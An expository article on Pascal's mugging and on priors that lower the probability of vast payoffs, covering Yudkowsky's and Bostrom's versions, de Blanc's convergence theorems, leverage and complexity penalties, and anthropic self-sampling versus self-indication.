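# Priors that lower the probability of vast payoffs

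## Why vast payoffs take over expected value

A prior is the probability that a reasoner gives a hypothesis before considering some piece of evidence; the posterior is the probability afterwards. Several writers on decision theory have proposed priors under which a hypothesis becomes less probable the more good or harm it puts at stake. These priors are meant to address a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises or threatens something enormous without offering any evidence, and an agent that weighs outcomes by their probabilities concludes that it ought to pay him. The name recalls Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument for wagering on God. The prize in Pascal's argument is infinite, but every quantity in the mugging is finite, so infinity can't explain the problem.

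The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes the rule of maximising this sum as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns choosing means to one's ends. Philosophers usually call value on the chooser's own scale "utility". *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that saves one person for certain with a charity that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second will probably save nobody, but the rule favours it because its expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives. This calculation assumes that 1,000 lives are worth exactly 1,000 times as much as one life. The assumption is called linear utility, and the mugging relies on it. The payoff of a hypothesis is the number of lives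 at stake in it.

Other rules for choosing under risk also have problems. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unwelcome features. A reckless theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of enormous gain. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. The third kind of theory denies that whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. Expected value with linear utility is reckless. A prior against vast payoffs keeps the expected value rule but lowers the probabilities that go into it, in the hope that a mere story will never make a vast payoff probable enough to act on.

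### Updating on evidence

Bayes' theorem describes how evidence should change the odds of a hypothesis. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio measures the evidence in bits, so each bit doubles the odds and ten bits multiply them by about 1,000.

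Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 20 times. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so the hypothesis that a particular one came up starts at odds of about a million to one against. Twenty bits of evidence bring it to even odds, and ten more bring it to about 1,000 to one in favour. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) uses this example to make such odds seem less forbidding. Anyone who watches the tosses ends up sure of a sequence that started at about a million to one against, because what they saw was more than a million times likelier if that sequence came up than if it did not.

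A small prior therefore delays learning without preventing it, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a bound on the delay. Suppose the true hypothesis has prior w and determines every observation. At each step, the agent assigns some probability to observations that don't occur. The sum of these probabilities over all steps is at most ln(1/w), which is about 14 for a prior of one in a million. Only a prior of exactly zero rules out learning altogether, although a small enough prior can make the bound useless in practice.

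### Short descriptions of very large numbers

One well-known way to set priors is to quantify Occam's razor. *Algorithmic Information Theory* recounts that in 1964 Ray Solomonoff considered what a universal computer would print if coin flips supplied its program. Any given n-bit program has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of coming up, so outputs that short programs can produce are more probable than outputs that need long ones. Under the corresponding complexity penalty for hypotheses, each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest full description, whose length is its Kolmogorov complexity, halves its prior probability. Every hypothesis keeps some probability, which evidence can then raise or lower.

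The description has to be a working program, and English is a poor guide to its length. Yudkowsky points out that a program simulating Thor's mind would be far longer than one simulating Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, even though Thor sounds like a simple explanation of lightning. The penalty for length looks severe by everyday standards, since 20 extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less probable.

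The complexity penalty is nonetheless far too mild to offset very large numbers, because they can have very short descriptions. In Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation, a single arrow is exponentiation, so 3↑5 = 3×3×3×3×3 = 243. A double arrow repeats the single one, so 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. A triple arrow repeats the double one, so 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), an exponential tower of threes more than seven trillion layers high. A tower of only four threes already has about 3.6 trillion digits. Nobody could write out 3↑↑↑3 in full, but a few lines of code can define it, because each added arrow just repeats the previous operation. The penalty depends on the length of that code, not on the time or memory needed to run it.

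### The mugging of 2007

Yudkowsky based a puzzle on this gap in an October 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A man demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. (The Matrix is the supposed computer simulation in which we live.) A full description of this story has to include an outer universe that can run arbitrarily large computations, and a man in an alley who is in contact with whoever operates it. The complexity penalty therefore makes the story extremely improbable, but not nearly improbable enough to offset a number as large as 3↑↑↑↑3. If its probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would give a number that, Yudkowsky writes, "is pretty much 3^^^^3" (the carets stand for arrows).

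Yudkowsky said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay the mugger, and he wanted to know which principle his refusal followed. A person can dismiss the mugger, but he was concerned about an artificial agent that followed Solomonoff's prior literally and would act on whatever expected value it calculated.

The problem arises even without a mugger. An agent that sums over all hypotheses must include those that nobody has mentioned. In some improbable ones, its slightest movement affects 3↑↑4 people, and in even less probable ones, it affects 3↑↑5. If payoffs grow faster than probabilities shrink, later terms in the sum are larger than earlier ones and the sum does not converge. *Pascal's Muggle* treats this as the real problem and the mugger as an illustration, and Yudkowsky regrets there that the 2007 post did not make this clear.

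### Bostrom's smaller numbers

The puzzle reached academic philosophy through *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a three-page dialogue between a mugger and a Pascal who maximises expected value, measured in happy days of life. At first, Pascal sensibly assigns lower probabilities to larger promises. He allows perhaps one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would repay the contents of his wallet tenfold, and a much smaller chance that he would repay them 2,000-fold, since he doubts the man has the money.

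The mugger then claims magical powers and asks Pascal how probable it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair exchange. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected gain is now 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up, so he hands over the wallet.

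Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, is agreeing to a single probability for every possible promise before he calculates any expected value. The mugger then only has to name a large enough payoff. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue with a Pascal who objects to giving a single probability, because he may find a promise less credible once he hears what it is.

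Yudkowsky objects instead that the numbers are too small. He is willing to give a random stranger less than one chance in a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) of being the lord of a simulation. The complexity penalty can justify that figure, since any story that needs more than 60 bits to specify has a prior below it. To outweigh the penalty, a payoff must grow faster than an exponential, which takes at least two exponentiations. With n binary digits one can write numbers up to about 2ⁿ, and a payoff of 2ⁿ lives multiplied by a prior of 2⁻ⁿ gives an expected value of about one life, however large n is. If the same digits are used as an exponent, the payoff can reach about 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and the expected value keeps growing with n even after multiplying by 2⁻ⁿ.

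A prior that halves with each extra bit of description can offset a payoff of a googol lives, but not a googolplex. A googol is 10¹⁰⁰, and 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If a mugger offers to save a googol lives, his story surely takes more than 332 bits to write out, since it must include the physics of its outer universe and the state of mind of its author. If it takes 400 bits, its prior is about 10⁻¹²⁰ and the expected payoff is 10⁻²⁰ of a life, which is not worth five dollars. If he instead offers a googolplex, which is 10 raised to the power of a googol, the story needs only one more exponentiation. Even a generous allowance of 20 extra bits lowers the prior only to about 10⁻¹²⁶. The expected payoff is then 10^(googol − 126) lives, and subtracting 126 from a googol makes no practical difference.

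Appealing to complexity would avoid the problem only if the story took about a googol bits to specify. Yudkowsky compares that with the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰, which would mean 10²⁰ bits for every atom.

| Payoff | Complexity that brings the expected payoff down to one unit |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸, as in Bostrom's dialogue | 60 bits |
| A googol | 332 bits |
| A googolplex | about 3.3 googol bits |
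| 3↑↑↑3 | about 1.6 times a tower of threes one layer shorter |

His complaint has force against a Pascal who calculates his credence from the complexity penalty. Bostrom's Pascal instead picks a credence and keeps to it, so 10¹⁸ is large enough for the mugging to work on him. The distinction still matters outside the thought experiment, because people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any appeal with high stakes. Yudkowsky objects that high stakes do not imply low probabilities, and that the standard methods should easily handle ordinary hypotheses about a universe of 10⁸⁰ atoms.

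### Why the opposite possibility does not cancel the threat

Most people who hear the puzzle soon reply that the mugger might do the reverse and kill the 3↑↑↑↑3 people only if he is paid. Pascal's original wager met the same reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a "perverse master", a god who punishes those who wager on him and rewards those who do not. Whether finite prizes cancel has to be calculated, though it is easy to suppose that they cancel when both are infinite.

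Let p be the probability that paying saves N lives and q the probability that paying costs N lives. The net expected payoff of paying is (p − q) × N. To keep it below one life, p and q must differ by less than 1/N. If N is a googolplex, they must agree to about a googol decimal places. The reply was meant to avoid giving anything a probability as small as 1/N, but it requires two probabilities to differ by less than that, with no reason why they should. In the comments under the 2007 post, Yudkowsky asks whether anyone can rely on the two being exactly equal when an agent simply computes them, without trying to make them equal. If they aren't, he adds, even a minute difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 will dominate the calculation. The agent's conduct would still depend on that difference if it were negative. Even if the priors were equal, the mugger's words would make the probabilities differ,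 since someone who will kill the people is not exactly as likely to say "I will save them" as someone who will save them. One commenter gives a plainer example, in which the mugger has robbed you before with smaller threats and has kept his word every time.

Hiller and Hasan give the cancellation reply its most careful defence. Their "many muggers" are all the other beings who might, for all Pascal knows, reward him for keeping his wallet. They argue that for every remote outcome of paying, there is a remote outcome of declining with the same probability and the same reward, and that the mugger draws attention only to the outcomes of paying. They add that his words are no evidence for his powers, and that asking for a wallet counts against him, since a being who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would hardly need one. In their view, Pascal may discount the offer because declining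 has an equally likely and equally large payoff, not because the offer's probability is small.

The point about evidence seems right, and it refutes the idea that the mugger's word must count in favour of paying, but it does not make the two sides equal. Hiller and Hasan concede that some of these possibilities may objectively be more likely than others, but claim that Pascal has no reason to rate one collection above the other. That may be enough for a person who has only a vague sense of the odds. But an agent with a definite prior has definite values for p and q, and exact symmetry would have to be built into the prior and survive every later piece of evidence.

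Symmetry between gains and losses would not make the sum converge either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Pasadena game, a coin-tossing gamble whose prizes alternate between gains and losses of increasing size. Adding the terms of its expected value in a different order can give any number, so the game has no expected value. An agent that faces vast gains matched by vast losses may also have options with no expected value.

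### Three requirements for a prior

If the opposite possibility does not cancel the threat, the prior has to assign the threat a lower probability. Such a prior must meet three requirements: refusal, convergence and responsiveness.

Refusal means that the agent keeps its money when a stranger offers nothing but words, however large a payoff he names. If an agent turns down a googolplex but pays for 3↑↑↑3, muggers will learn to name larger numbers.

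Convergence means that every action has a finite expected value when summed over all hypotheses, including those nobody has proposed. Infinite expected values cannot guide a choice. In the St Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is 2ⁿ if that happens on toss n. Each possible length of game adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out that a one-half chance of playing the game and a version with every prize doubled also have infinite expected value, although the doubled version is clearly the best of the three. The complexity penalty alone does not guarantee convergence. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that under priors with this penalty, a computable utility function has convergent expected values only if it is bounded.

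Responsiveness means that evidence an agent could actually receive can persuade it that a great deal is at stake. In a comment under the 2007 post, Yudkowsky recalls the physicists who had to work out whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They would have been wrong to skip the calculation because anything so deadly must be improbable, since events do not become rarer in proportion to the harm they do. Raising a prior of one over a googolplex to even odds would take about 3.3 googol bits of evidence, more than anyone will ever have. Yudkowsky uses the name "Pascal's Muggle" for an agent in that condition, which no sight or experiment can persuade.

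A prior can easily meet some of these requirements but not others. A complexity penalty alone is responsive, since a few hundred bits of evidence will overcome a prior of 2⁻⁴²⁰, but it doesn't make the agent refuse the mugger or make its expected-value sums converge. Adding a rule that gives probability zero to every payoff above 10²⁰ lives fixes both problems, but the agent could then never learn that more than 10²⁰ lives depended on its actions.

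## How fast the probability must fall

Priors that decline steadily as the payoff grows lie between a complexity penalty alone and an outright ban on vast payoffs. The first thing to settle is how steeply they should decline. In the simplest family, the probability of a payoff of exactly N lives is proportional to 1/Nˢ, where the exponent s is the slope and a larger s makes the decline steeper.

The probabilities must add up to one, so the sum of 1/Nˢ over all N must be finite. The expected payoff must also be finite. It multiplies each probability by N, so it is proportional to the sum of 1/Nˢ⁻¹. Grouping the numbers by doublings (1, then 2 and 3, then 4 to 7, and so on) shows when such sums are finite. If the exponent is 1, the group that starts at 1,024 has 1,024 members contributing roughly 1/1,024 each. Every group contributes about the same amount, so the sum grows without limit. If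 the exponent is larger than 1, each group contributes a fixed fraction of what the previous group did, so the sum is finite. The probabilities can therefore add up to one only if s exceeds 1, and the expected payoff is finite only if s exceeds 2.

| Probability of exactly N lives, proportional to | Probability of at least N lives, roughly proportional to | Can it add up to one? | Is the expected payoff finite? |
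|---|---|---|---|
| 1/N | – | No | No |
| 1/N¹·⁵ | 1/√N | Yes | No |
| 1/N² | 1/N | Yes | No |
| 1/N³ | 1/N² | Yes | Yes |

The most natural rule is in the third row. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's Mugging* describes a prior with roughly a 1 in 10ⁿ chance that someone can affect 10ⁿ people. A mugger gains nothing by adding zeros, because every offer has the same expected value. But if the rule means a 1 in N chance of affecting at least N people, the probability of affecting exactly N is 1/N − 1/(N + 1), or 1/(N(N + 1)), which amounts to a slope of 2. The expected payoff is then 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit, so the rule is exactly at the border and fails. Payoffs up to a googol contribute only about 230 lives, but payoffs up to a googolplex contribute about 2.3 googol. If an agent ignored payoffs above some size, its answer would depend on the size it chose.

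If the prior falls faster, the sum converges, but the agent needs more evidence before it believes in a vast payoff. If the probability of at least N lives is 1/N, it takes about 332 bits of evidence to bring a payoff of at least a googol lives to even odds. If the probability is 1/N², it takes about 664 bits. Anyone who wants the agent to stay responsive to evidence will therefore look for a prior that falls only just fast enough for the sum to converge.

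Priors that fall smoothly are a poor guide to priors over programs, however. Because every prior must add up to one, the probability of N lives must be below 1/N for most N, but it can be above 1/N for infinitely many others. For example, the numbers 3↑3, 3↑↑3, 3↑↑↑3 and so on are so far apart that their reciprocals add up to less than 1/20, so a prior can give each of them a probability above its reciprocal and still add up to one. The complexity penalty does this for all the larger ones, because they have such short descriptions.

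### De Blanc's theorems

Peter de Blanc, a mathematician at Temple University, proved that the trouble extends to a broad class of priors. His 2007 paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, concerns an agent that faces an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent supplies an input, the environment returns an output, and the agent's utility depends on it. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, k. Its hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far, each with positive probability.

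De Blanc assumes that the utility's absolute value is never less than some unbounded computable function, so the utility is itself unbounded. He also assumes that the prior has a computable lower bound, meaning that an algorithm can take the number of any program in a standard list and return a positive fraction no greater than the probability of the hypothesis that the program expresses. The probabilities themselves need not be computable. The complexity penalty satisfies the second assumption because the length of any program for a hypothesis sets a minimum for the hypothesis's probability.

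The proof uses a function B, where B(x) is the largest output that any of the first x programs in the list produces on input k, leaving out programs that never halt. No computable function F exceeds B everywhere. If one did, a program could find its own position p in the list and output F(p). That program is among the first p, so B(p) would be at least F(p), contradicting the assumption that F exceeds B. De Blanc compares B with the Busy Beaver numbers, which measure the most that halting programs of a given size can do and also outgrow every computable function.

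We can turn the program that sets the record B(x) into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis reproduces every result the agent has seen, and on input k it returns an output whose utility is at least B(x) in size. This conversion is mechanical, so a computable function of x gives a lower bound on the hypothesis's probability. But B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. So for infinitely many x, the size of the utility is greater than one divided by the probability, and their product is at least one. The sum that defines expected utility therefore has infinitely many terms of size one or more, and it cannot converge.

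*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves a second theorem, about an agent that exchanges actions and perceptions with its environment forever. The agent's utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. If a computer can verify from finite beginnings of such sequences that utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility has no limit in either direction, expected utility is always undefined. Experience does not help, because the environments that cause the problem assign probability 1 to everything the agent has seen so far, so their posterior probabilities are never lower than their priors.

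### De Blanc's ways out

De Blanc considers the simplest remedy to be a bounded utility function, which guarantees convergence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) in effect adopt this remedy in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They extend AIXI, a theoretical agent that weights computable environments by a complexity penalty, so that it can pursue goals other than reward. To ensure that a best policy exists, they require utility to be continuous, which means that two histories must have nearly equal value if they agree for long enough. Every continuous function on their space of histories is bounded. A bound alone would not ensure that a best policy exists. In one of their examples, the agent receives 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at time t. The reward is always below 1 but increases with every step the agent waits, so there is no best policy.

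Another way to keep expected utility finite is to use an uncomputable utility function. De Blanc's example is a utility equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's perceptions. This is unbounded, but it grows so slowly that its expectation is finite under his paper's example prior, which gives each program in a list half the weight of the one before. Such a utility function is of little use to someone who wants to save lives. An agent could also consider fewer hypotheses, perhaps excluding some computable environments.

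De Blanc's remaining suggestion is to let utility depend on something other than perceptions. He calls the dependence on perceptions perhaps his most questionable assumption, and compares it to supposing that people care about their perception of their family and friends rather than the family and friends themselves. The payoff in Pascal's mugging is a number of lives, most of which the agent will never perceive, so his theorems do not apply directly to it.

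*The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* gives a similar argument, using a program that first reproduces every observation the agent has made. The program then calculates m↑↑↑m for some number m and simulates one long, happy human life that many times. Reproducing the observations takes a huge number of bits, C, which is the same for every m. Specifying m takes roughly another log₂ m bits, so the program's prior is about 2⁻ᶜ/m. Its payoff is m↑↑↑m lives, so the sum of prior times payoff over all m cannot converge. The argument assumes that identical lives each add the same value, and that calculating m↑↑↑m does not itself create anything of value. Anyone who accepts that utility is linear in lives therefore cannot avoid divergence under the complexity penalty by changing what utility depends on.

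### The penny offer

The obvious fix is to divide each hypothesis's probability by its payoff. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty, following the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that few people can be uniquely placed to affect many others. Yudkowsky also shows that the penalty alone is not enough.

A mugger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 people for five dollars. The agent puts the probability that he will do so at exactly 1/3↑↑↑3, so it expects to save one life. It asks whether he would save one five-hundredth as many people for a penny, and he agrees. The payoff is now 500 times smaller and the probability 500 times greater, so the agent still expects to save one life, and it hands over the penny. The mugger could not have persuaded the agent by naming a larger number, but lowering the price worked even though he gave no evidence for his claim.

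The agent must also consider offers that nobody has made. If it gives probability 1/N to saving N lives, 1/(N + 1) to saving N + 1 lives, and so on, each possibility adds one life to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite. The probabilities also sum to infinity, so the hypotheses cannot be mutually exclusive. The probabilities would be consistent if each were the probability of saving at least that many lives, but the expected payoff would still be infinite, as it was for the slope of 2.

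### Combining the two penalties

Yudkowsky's answer is to apply the leverage and complexity penalties together. Let k be the length in bits of a hypothesis's shortest program and N its payoff, counting any payoff below one life as one. The combined prior is

c × 2⁻ᵏ / N,

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying by the payoff cancels the division by N, so each hypothesis contributes at most c × 2⁻ᵏ lives to the expected total. The size of the payoff no longer matters.

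These contributions have a finite sum if the programs are self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. When coin tosses generate the program, as in Solomonoff's scheme, they can then produce only one complete program, so the probabilities 2⁻ᵏ of all the programs add up to at most one. The expected payoff is therefore at most c. Yudkowsky wrote that with both penalties "the whole thing should converge", and it does as long as N counts every life that depends on the agent's choice. The constant c need not be small, but it is at most 2ʲ if the simplest hypothesis with a payoff of one life takes j bits.

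The penny offer now fails. If the mugger's story takes 400 bits to describe, paying him saves about c × 10⁻¹²⁰ lives in expectation, whether he promises to save a googol lives or 3↑↑↑3. The endless series of larger offers also fails, because most of its numbers have no short description.

The combined prior is close to the shallowest one that could work. The shortest description of a typical number N is slightly longer than its log₂ N binary digits, because it also has to indicate where it ends. The complexity penalty is therefore slightly more severe than 1/N, and dividing by N again gives a slope just over the border at 2. For 3↑↑↑3, which has a short description, the combined prior is still close to 1/N. In the series of programs that simulate m↑↑↑m lives, the extra bits that mark the end of a description are needed to keep the sum finite. If specifying m took only log₂ m bits, dividing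 by the payoff would leave contributions of about 2⁻ᶜ/m, which have an infinite sum. A self-delimiting description could use log₂ m + 2 log₂ log₂ m bits, which divides each contribution by a further (log₂ m)² and makes the sum finite.

Convergence also depends on what N counts. *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* argues that the case for a leverage penalty gives no reason for the expected population of the universe to be finite. The penalty does not apply to a world with 3↑↑↑3 inhabitants if the agent can affect only one of them. This is harmless as long as the agent's choice really affects only one. But if the world contains 3↑↑↑3 copies of the agent, all making the same choice, a policy for all of them has enormous effects, and the sum diverges again unless N counts those effects.

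### The assumption that the combined prior breaks

Suppose the agent perceives the payoff, so that de Blanc's theorems apply. The combined prior still makes the expectation converge, so it must violate one of his assumptions. It gives positive probability to every computable hypothesis with a finite payoff, but it has no computable lower bound.

This point came up in a 2011 online discussion, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*. One participant proposed numbering the hypotheses and giving the nth a probability of 1/2ⁿ divided by its utility, which is effectively the combined prior, but suspected that it was too simple for de Blanc to have missed. Another replied that the utility of a hypothesis is undefined if its program never halts, whereas a computable lower bound has to return an answer for every program. An algorithm can't wait for N before answering, because the program may never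 output it. It also can't safely assume some very large N, because the outputs of halting programs eventually exceed any computable guess.

A third participant thought the theorem easy to "oversell", since it depends on this odd demand for an answer about programs that may be meaningless. That is a fair criticism of the claim that unbounded utilities are useless under any prior. But an agent that gives up the lower bound can no longer find a minimum for a program's prior just by reading the program, as it can under the complexity penalty. Under the combined prior, it may have to run the program for longer than any computable function can predict. If the program describes a world that keeps producing people whom the agent can affect, the estimate of its prior keeps falling, and the agent may never know whether the estimate is final. The expected payoff is finite, but the agent has no general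 way to calculate it to a known accuracy.

The combined prior also weakens the guarantee that the agent will learn quickly. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) restates the result that a predictor using Solomonoff's prior makes at most a fixed multiple of K wrong predictions about a computable binary sequence, where K is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, so it learns simple laws quickly. The more general limit on total error is the natural logarithm of one over the prior, and the combined prior raises this limit by the natural logarithm of N. The increase is about 230 for a simple law that puts a googol lives at stake, and about 2.3 googol for one that puts a googolplex at stake. The agent won't necessarily make that many errors, but the theorem no longer rules them out.

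Dividing by N gives hypotheses with infinite payoffs a probability of zero. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, an essay defending priors that fall in proportion to the payoff, accepts this as a way of avoiding the paradoxes of infinite value. A commenter replies that someone who woke up in heaven and stayed there for millennia would still have to be certain that it would end. The commenter extends the objection to hypotheses under which every payoff is finite but the expected payoff is infinite, as in the St Petersburg game. A convergent prior must also give these hypotheses a probability of zero, and no finite amount of evidence can change that. Responsiveness therefore fails completely for them, even though the combined prior leaves every hypothesis with a definite finite payoff open to evidence in principle.

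### How far evidence can raise the stakes

A finite expected payoff also limits what later evidence can do. Let h be a hypothesis, N(h) its payoff and E everything the agent observes. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of h is P(h) × P(E given h) / P(E). The expected payoff after seeing E is therefore

[the sum over all h of P(h) × P(E given h) × N(h)] / P(E).

Since P(E given h) is at most one, the sum in brackets is no greater than the expected payoff before E, which is at most c under the combined prior. The expected number of lives at stake after E is therefore at most c/P(E). If the agent gave E a one-in-a-billion chance beforehand, this limit is a billion times c, whether the mugger promised a googolplex lives or 3↑↑↑3.

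The ceiling is less protective than it looks, because P(E) is the probability of the exact observation. A record of 100 coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so the bound would allow an agent that had seen one to expect 10³⁰ × c lives to be at stake. The tosses would not raise its expectation if every hypothesis made them equally likely, but the bound alone cannot establish that. Any ordinary minute of experience also contains far more detail than 100 tosses. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of sensory data could have a likelihood ratio of at most 10^(10²⁶). If the same limit applies to how improbable the data can be, a lifetime's experience could raise the ceiling to 10^(10²⁶) × c lives, which is far less than a googolplex but still too high to restrain anyone in practice.

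Part of the complexity penalty also stops counting against the mugger once he has named a number. Specifying that exact number takes bits, but the hypothesis that he is lying must account for it too, so those bits count equally against both hypotheses. The division by N and the extra description of an outer universe and its powers still count against his honesty. They may be ample reason to keep the five dollars, but the penalty is smaller than the full length of his story suggests.

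The essay on the dogmatic solution allows evidence to overcome its author's initial scepticism. The author wants an agent to reject the argument that one cannot rule out a vast payoff, but to listen when someone gives a good reason to believe there is a small but definite chance of one. For instance, the agent can still vote in a close election, where one vote has about a 1/N chance of changing the result and the result affects about N people.

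A stronger guarantee also depends on the agent's own probabilities. The expected payoff after E, averaged over every possible E with weights P(E), equals the expected payoff before E. So by the agent's own reckoning, the chance of seeing evidence that raises the expected payoff to x lives or more is at most c/x. But a mugger chooses what to show, and the agent may have misjudged how often people can stage such things. If the agent gives some spectacle a one-in-a-billion chance, but a skilled conjuror can produce it at will, the conjuror can raise the ceiling a billionfold.

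## Deriving the penalty from one's place in a population

Together with a complexity penalty, the leverage penalty makes the sums converge, but that is no reason to think it true, because a prior is supposed to describe how likely things are. One commenter under *Pascal's Muggle* argues that people may revise a scale of value to express their preferences better, but should never adjust a probability because a utility calculation has gone wrong. Yudkowsky had a similar worry in *Pascal's Mugging* about penalising hypotheses for the computation they need: "This is a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" A defender of the leverage penalty therefore needs a reason, independent of the mugging problem, to think that people rarely hold the fates of enormous numbers of others.

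### Hanson's comment

Robin Hanson suggested such a reason in a two-sentence comment under *Pascal's Mugging*. Other commenters had proposed a low prior for any state of the world in which many people are hurt. Hanson thought it more promising to assume that such states have "a low correlation with what any random person claims" they can bring about.

The earlier proposal makes a populous universe improbable. Hanson's lowers only the probability that the people in such a universe depend on this particular man in an alley, or on whoever he is talking to, so it can still respond to evidence that the universe is populous. If an astronomer discovers a trillion inhabited planets, a penalty on leverage gives no reason to doubt the discovery, because making it gives the astronomer no power over anyone on those planets.

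Michael Vassar replied that the low correlation was "fairly trivially provable", which prompted Yudkowsky to look for the proof. Yudkowsky wrote that if 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, they cannot all have sole control over one another's existence. The probability that any one person's choice decides everyone's fate must therefore fall in proportion to the number of people. A country of ten million people has at most one dictator, so someone who knew only that they lived there should put their chance of being the dictator at no more than one in ten million. The mugger claims that his listener has similar power over a far larger population.

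### Counting who can be responsible

*Pascal's Muggle* makes the argument more exact. Yudkowsky calls people solely responsible for an event if the causal chain leading to it passes through at most ten people's decisions, so at most ten people can be solely responsible for any one event. He also counts only events so important that no more than about ten of them could determine how a person's life turns out. He concludes that a randomly selected agent has at most a 100/X chance of being solely responsible for the fates of X people.

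Counting the pairs of responsible and dependent people shows why. If each person's fate in a world of M people depends on at most ten events, and each event has at most ten people responsible for it, then at most 100 people are responsible for any one person's fate. The world therefore contains at most 100 × M such pairs. If K people are each responsible for X others, they account for K × X of these pairs. So K × X is at most 100 × M, and the fraction K/M is at most 100/X. This limit does not depend on M, so the mugger gains nothing by adding more people to his story.

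By the same count, M people share at most 100 × M pairs, so each is responsible for at most 100 fates on average. An agent that knows nothing about its position and reasons as if it were a random inhabitant of some finite world therefore expects to be responsible for at most 100 fates, however it distributes its probability over worlds. This is stronger than the bound of 100/X, which by itself would allow an infinite expectation, and it gives an independent reason to want a convergent prior like the combined one.

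One commenter tries to avoid the penalty with a case involving very small harms. A lord of the Matrix runs simulated civilisations one after another. In each run, he offers a few people the chance to prevent a speck of dust from getting in one person's eye in each of the next googolplex runs. Each offer puts a googolplex specks at stake, but perhaps one person in a billion receives one, so people with such vast influence are not especially rare.

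The count still holds because a life has room for only so many specks. Suppose each run has ten billion people, none of whom can get more than ten billion specks in their eyes. A run then has room for 10²⁰ specks. If the lord makes an offer in every run and people refuse, the specks due in later runs soon exceed 10²⁰, so the later offers cannot all be honest. To keep his word, he would have to make offers in only a minute fraction of runs, and the people receiving them would be rare again. The number of specks that depend on the average person cannot exceed the number that the average life can hold.

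Yudkowsky also restates the bound in terms of causal graphs rather than people. These graphs represent events as nodes and influences as arrows between them. In a finite graph, a randomly selected node has at most about a 100/3↑↑↑3 chance of being in a unique position with respect to 3↑↑↑3 others. He leaves infinite graphs aside, suggesting that if problems arise only there, infinity itself may be the cause.

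### Self-sampling and self-indication

The count is simple arithmetic, but applying it to oneself takes a further assumption, since nobody picked the mugger's listener at random. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, describes the two best-known rules for reasoning about one's own place among observers. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers in some suitable reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also treat their own existence as evidence. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* explains that this is because a universe with more people is more likely to contain any particular person.

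Self-sampling can also be defended on grounds unrelated to muggers. In a large enough universe, chance will produce some freak observer with any given experience, so every theory of such a universe predicts that somebody will see whatever a physicist has just seen. Neal notes that self-sampling might therefore appear necessary if any observation is to count as evidence. Physicists who reason as if they were randomly chosen from all observers can say that what they saw would be common under one theory and rare under another.

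The two rules treat leverage very differently. Suppose there are only two possible worlds. The small world has 10¹⁰ people, none with unusual power. The large world has a googol people, one of whom decides whether all the others live. The large world has a prior of 10⁻²⁰, and the small world has the rest. In both worlds, one person in a million hears a false offer like the mugger's, while the pivotal person in the large world hears a true one. Someone who has just heard an offer wonders which of these people they are.

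Self-sampling weights each position by the prior probability of its world times the fraction of that world's people who occupy it. Self-indication uses the number of people in the position instead of the fraction.

| | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a false offer in the small world | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁴ |
| Weight of a false offer in the large world | 10⁻²⁶ | 10⁷⁴ |
| Weight of the true offer in the large world | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |
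| Probability that this offer is true | 10⁻¹¹⁴ | 10⁻⁹⁴ |
| Expected number of lives saved by paying | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁶ |

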